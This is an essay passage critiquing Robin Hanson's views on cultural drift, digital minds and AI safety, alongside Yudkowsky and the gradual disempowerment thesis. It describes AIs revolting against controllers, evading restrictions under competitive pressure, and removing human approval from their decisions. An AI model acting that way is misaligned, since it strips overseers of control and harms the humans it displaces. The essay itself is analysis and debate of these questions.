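Hanson can consistently object both to enslaving AIs and to giving them many rights, because his remedy for cultural drift requires freedom for cultures, not necessarily for individual minds. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* he uses "capitalism" to mean behaviour that for-profit ventures direct with tools such as share prices, hostile takeovers and clear performance measures, rather than a world of free individual choices. An AI could live under such management with little say over its own life, while its firm's culture stayed free to differ from others and to fail.

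Digital minds might not want their cultures to evolve either. One commenter pointed out that if alignment is hard, a superhuman AI will face the same problem when it considers building a better successor, and may hold back for fear of what the successor would want. A group of such AIs might ban strange new cultures for the same reasons frightened humans would. Hanson doesn't discuss this possibility in these posts. Strong competition would make such a ban harder to keep.

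### The charge against AI safety

Hanson concludes in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that the loss of adaptation is "yet another neglected cost of AI safety efforts." If humans controlled digital minds closely enough to stop them from forming their own norms, the whole civilization, including humans, would keep drifting. He also thinks the minds might eventually revolt, with bad results for the humans who had controlled them. He would rather let digital minds change their values about as much as biological humans would have changed theirs without them, even if the change happens much sooner.

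People who work on AI safety could accept that this drawback exists but doubt that it is large. Hanson says the harm from drift builds up over generations. If AIs might kill everyone, ten or twenty years of tight control would be a small sacrifice for finding out how to prevent that. To answer them, Hanson would have to show that temporary controls tend to become permanent, as he argued about the long reflection.

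They could also restrict AIs without dictating their culture. A law against murder leaves people free to disagree about marriage, work and God, and Hanson wants humans and AIs to share such laws. In *My Politics* he objects to "overly aggressive and crude efforts" to align AIs or give them rights, which doesn't rule out careful ones. But strong selection would reward AIs for evading careful restrictions too. If breaking a rule saved a group of AIs 2% of its costs, and its rivals had only 1% to spare, the group would gain a great deal by getting around the rule.

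### Culture that no longer needs people

In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that Hanson's remedy might make worse. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they relied on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AIs can do all this, people may gradually lose their influence without any AI revolt.

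Culture has so far depended on human minds, so a custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. Once AIs write, choose and pass on much of the culture, ideas can spread widely without being good for humans, even if the AIs aren't hostile.

Hanson also relies on bad customs destroying the groups that keep them, and he wants competition among AIs to make this happen again. But that competition would favour customs that keep AIs in business. One commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why we would want more adaptive AI cultures, since the obvious adaptation would be to stop involving humans. For example, a firm that needs a person to approve every decision will lose to one that doesn't.

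Another commenter on the post complained that Hanson conflates several meanings of "adaptive". A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its human members survive and have children. An AI can be good at making profits, which leads its owner to run more copies of it. For isolated peasants, the first two mostly went together, because a custom spread when the families who kept it had children who survived. The spread of AIs would depend on profit and have little to do with human children. The commenter added that even among humans, a culture's success at spreading no longer matches its success at helping members have children, since capitalist societies have low birth rates, firms push employees to put work before family, and advertisers sell them things that compete with having children.

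Hanson proposes to raise human fertility by giving parents a share of the taxes their children will later pay. Parents could sell that share to investors, who would then profit from helping people have children. This might work in an economy that needs human workers. But if the AI remedy arrives first and AI can do any job for less, children will earn little and pay little tax, so investors would have almost nothing to buy.

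The AI remedy would therefore mainly help civilization. It might keep innovation going and fill the galaxy with thriving cultures while human birth rates kept falling and people grew lonelier. In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson advises humans to join the winners where they can and to own a bit of everything. He points out that landowners could have bought into the new factories during the Industrial Revolution, but mostly held on to their land instead. Following this advice may help someone do well in the transition, but it won't make her culture healthier.

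### Whether survival is a reason to care

Hanson is right that maladaptive lineages disappear, but this gives people less reason to value adaptiveness than he suggests. A lineage can achieve a great deal before it disappears, and outsiders can carry on its work. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, have almost died out, yet people still copy their chairs, which might count as descendants under Hanson's broad definition.

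The argument also helps only people whose most cherished values can survive in an adaptive package. Hanson advises people to mix what they love into such a package and drop what gets in the way. That is good advice for someone who loves the violin, but useless to someone who mainly loves equality between men and women, if that equality turns out to lower the birth rate. When a reader asked how to tell which values we can save, Hanson said there is no easy way and that we will have to place our bets.

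In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle*, Hanson calls adaptiveness his usual standard for "moral truth". He argues that conscience mostly reflects our genes and what our parents and teachers believed, so a strong moral feeling is evidence only that a view has lasted for a while. He would give much more weight to market estimates of a society's future success, and would treat happiness and suffering as weak signs of whether a practice is adaptive.

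This claim differs from the one about lineages and is much less plausible. The earlier claim was that you need to survive to get what you want, while this one is that whatever helps a society survive is right. Suppose markets forecast that a country would last longer with slavery. Under the first claim, an abolitionist would have a problem, but only the second implies that she may be wrong about slavery. Hanson's suspicion of conscience doesn't establish the second claim, because showing that conscience is an unreliable guide to what is right doesn't show that survival is a reliable one.

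Hanson doesn't seem to rely on the standard consistently. In the Info-Tech interview, he wants the future to contain people who are content or find their lives meaningful. If contentment were only a sign of adaptiveness, he would have no reason to want it once he knew a civilization was growing.

Few people value adaptiveness now, partly because of what Hanson calls a taboo on "social Darwinism", and those who do could also stop. Strong selection would favour adaptive behaviour whether or not anyone valued it. When selection is weak, people have to value adaptive behaviour deliberately, and that value can drift like any other.

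### What selection would keep

Yudkowsky's three examples of values whose loss could ruin everything were boredom, contact with reality and conscious experience. Competition would protect contact with reality fairly well, since a mind living in a pleasant illusion would soon lose its customers. It is less certain to protect consciousness or the enjoyment of novelty, since these might not help a mind compete. Hanson says in *My Politics* that he presumes future AIs will be conscious, and all his other hopes for them depend on that presumption.

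His account of history suggests kindness is less secure. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he uses "good" for following shared norms, such as helping and not threatening, and "evil" for competing for power while evading them. He thinks most evolution has come from evil in this sense. Predators evolved bigger brains than their prey, foragers got smarter by scheming while pretending to serve the group, and war drove cultural change among farmers. He expects capitalism to tame our present norms in the same way, leaving some that reduce the harm from competition and, "if we are lucky", some of what we find precious.

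Readers objected that he underrates cooperation. Cells joined to form bodies, and groups whose members help one another often beat groups of selfish individuals. This is a good reason to expect successful AIs to cooperate with useful partners, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind to those with nothing to offer, who might eventually include most humans.

Open inquiry has a similar problem. One reader suspected that a culture under pressure would keep such a value in name but define it more narrowly whenever upholding it became a disadvantage. A company might celebrate free discussion but make an exception for its products, then for its suppliers, then for its politics. The reader feared that we may have to choose between total adaptation and total stasis. Hanson answered a related question by saying that capitalists want to please customers, and that some of the resulting habits may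 get locked in. He is again relying on legacies, and he might not choose the ones that last.

### Whether he now wants to steer

In an older essay, *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, Hanson compared the future to a wide, fast, murky river at night. As one reader summarized it, he advised people to try hard to see where the river would take them if they did nothing, because humanity will probably do little to steer. In *The End of Culture*, by contrast, he calls for "deliberate steering" to replace the accidental selection of cultures.

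In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson observes that most possible solutions to cultural drift give humanity little conscious control over its future, but his favourite would give it a good deal. A large polity would let betting markets choose its policies. Perhaps 30% of the score used to judge them would depend on a sacred long-term goal, such as how soon a million people live in space, and the rest on things like peace, income, respect and leisure.

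His plan differs from the world government he had opposed, which would hold values fixed. He still objected to such a government in May 2026, when he argued that our shared values have been drifting so fast that they are "not so precious", and that it would be bad to build one to protect them. Under his plan, one polity would aim at a result, and its people could change in almost any way that didn't delay it. A goal of putting a million people in space settles much less than Yudkowsky wants to, because it leaves open what those people will be like.

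But the plan has to work without the feedback that selection used to provide. Hanson (2026) titled one of his September posts "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". A forecast about the next few centuries can't be fully tested until everyone who traded on it has died. Traders can still profit from shifts in opinion before then, but those shifts may come from fashion, which the markets are supposed to correct.

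Under the plan, one generation would also bind others. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, Hanson says citizens should be proud to sacrifice for the sacred goal and ashamed to abandon it. In 2023 he told Grace that it would be unfair to restrict what our descendants become. His plan would need people in 2300 to feel ashamed of giving up a goal their ancestors chose, but by his own theory that feeling can drift.
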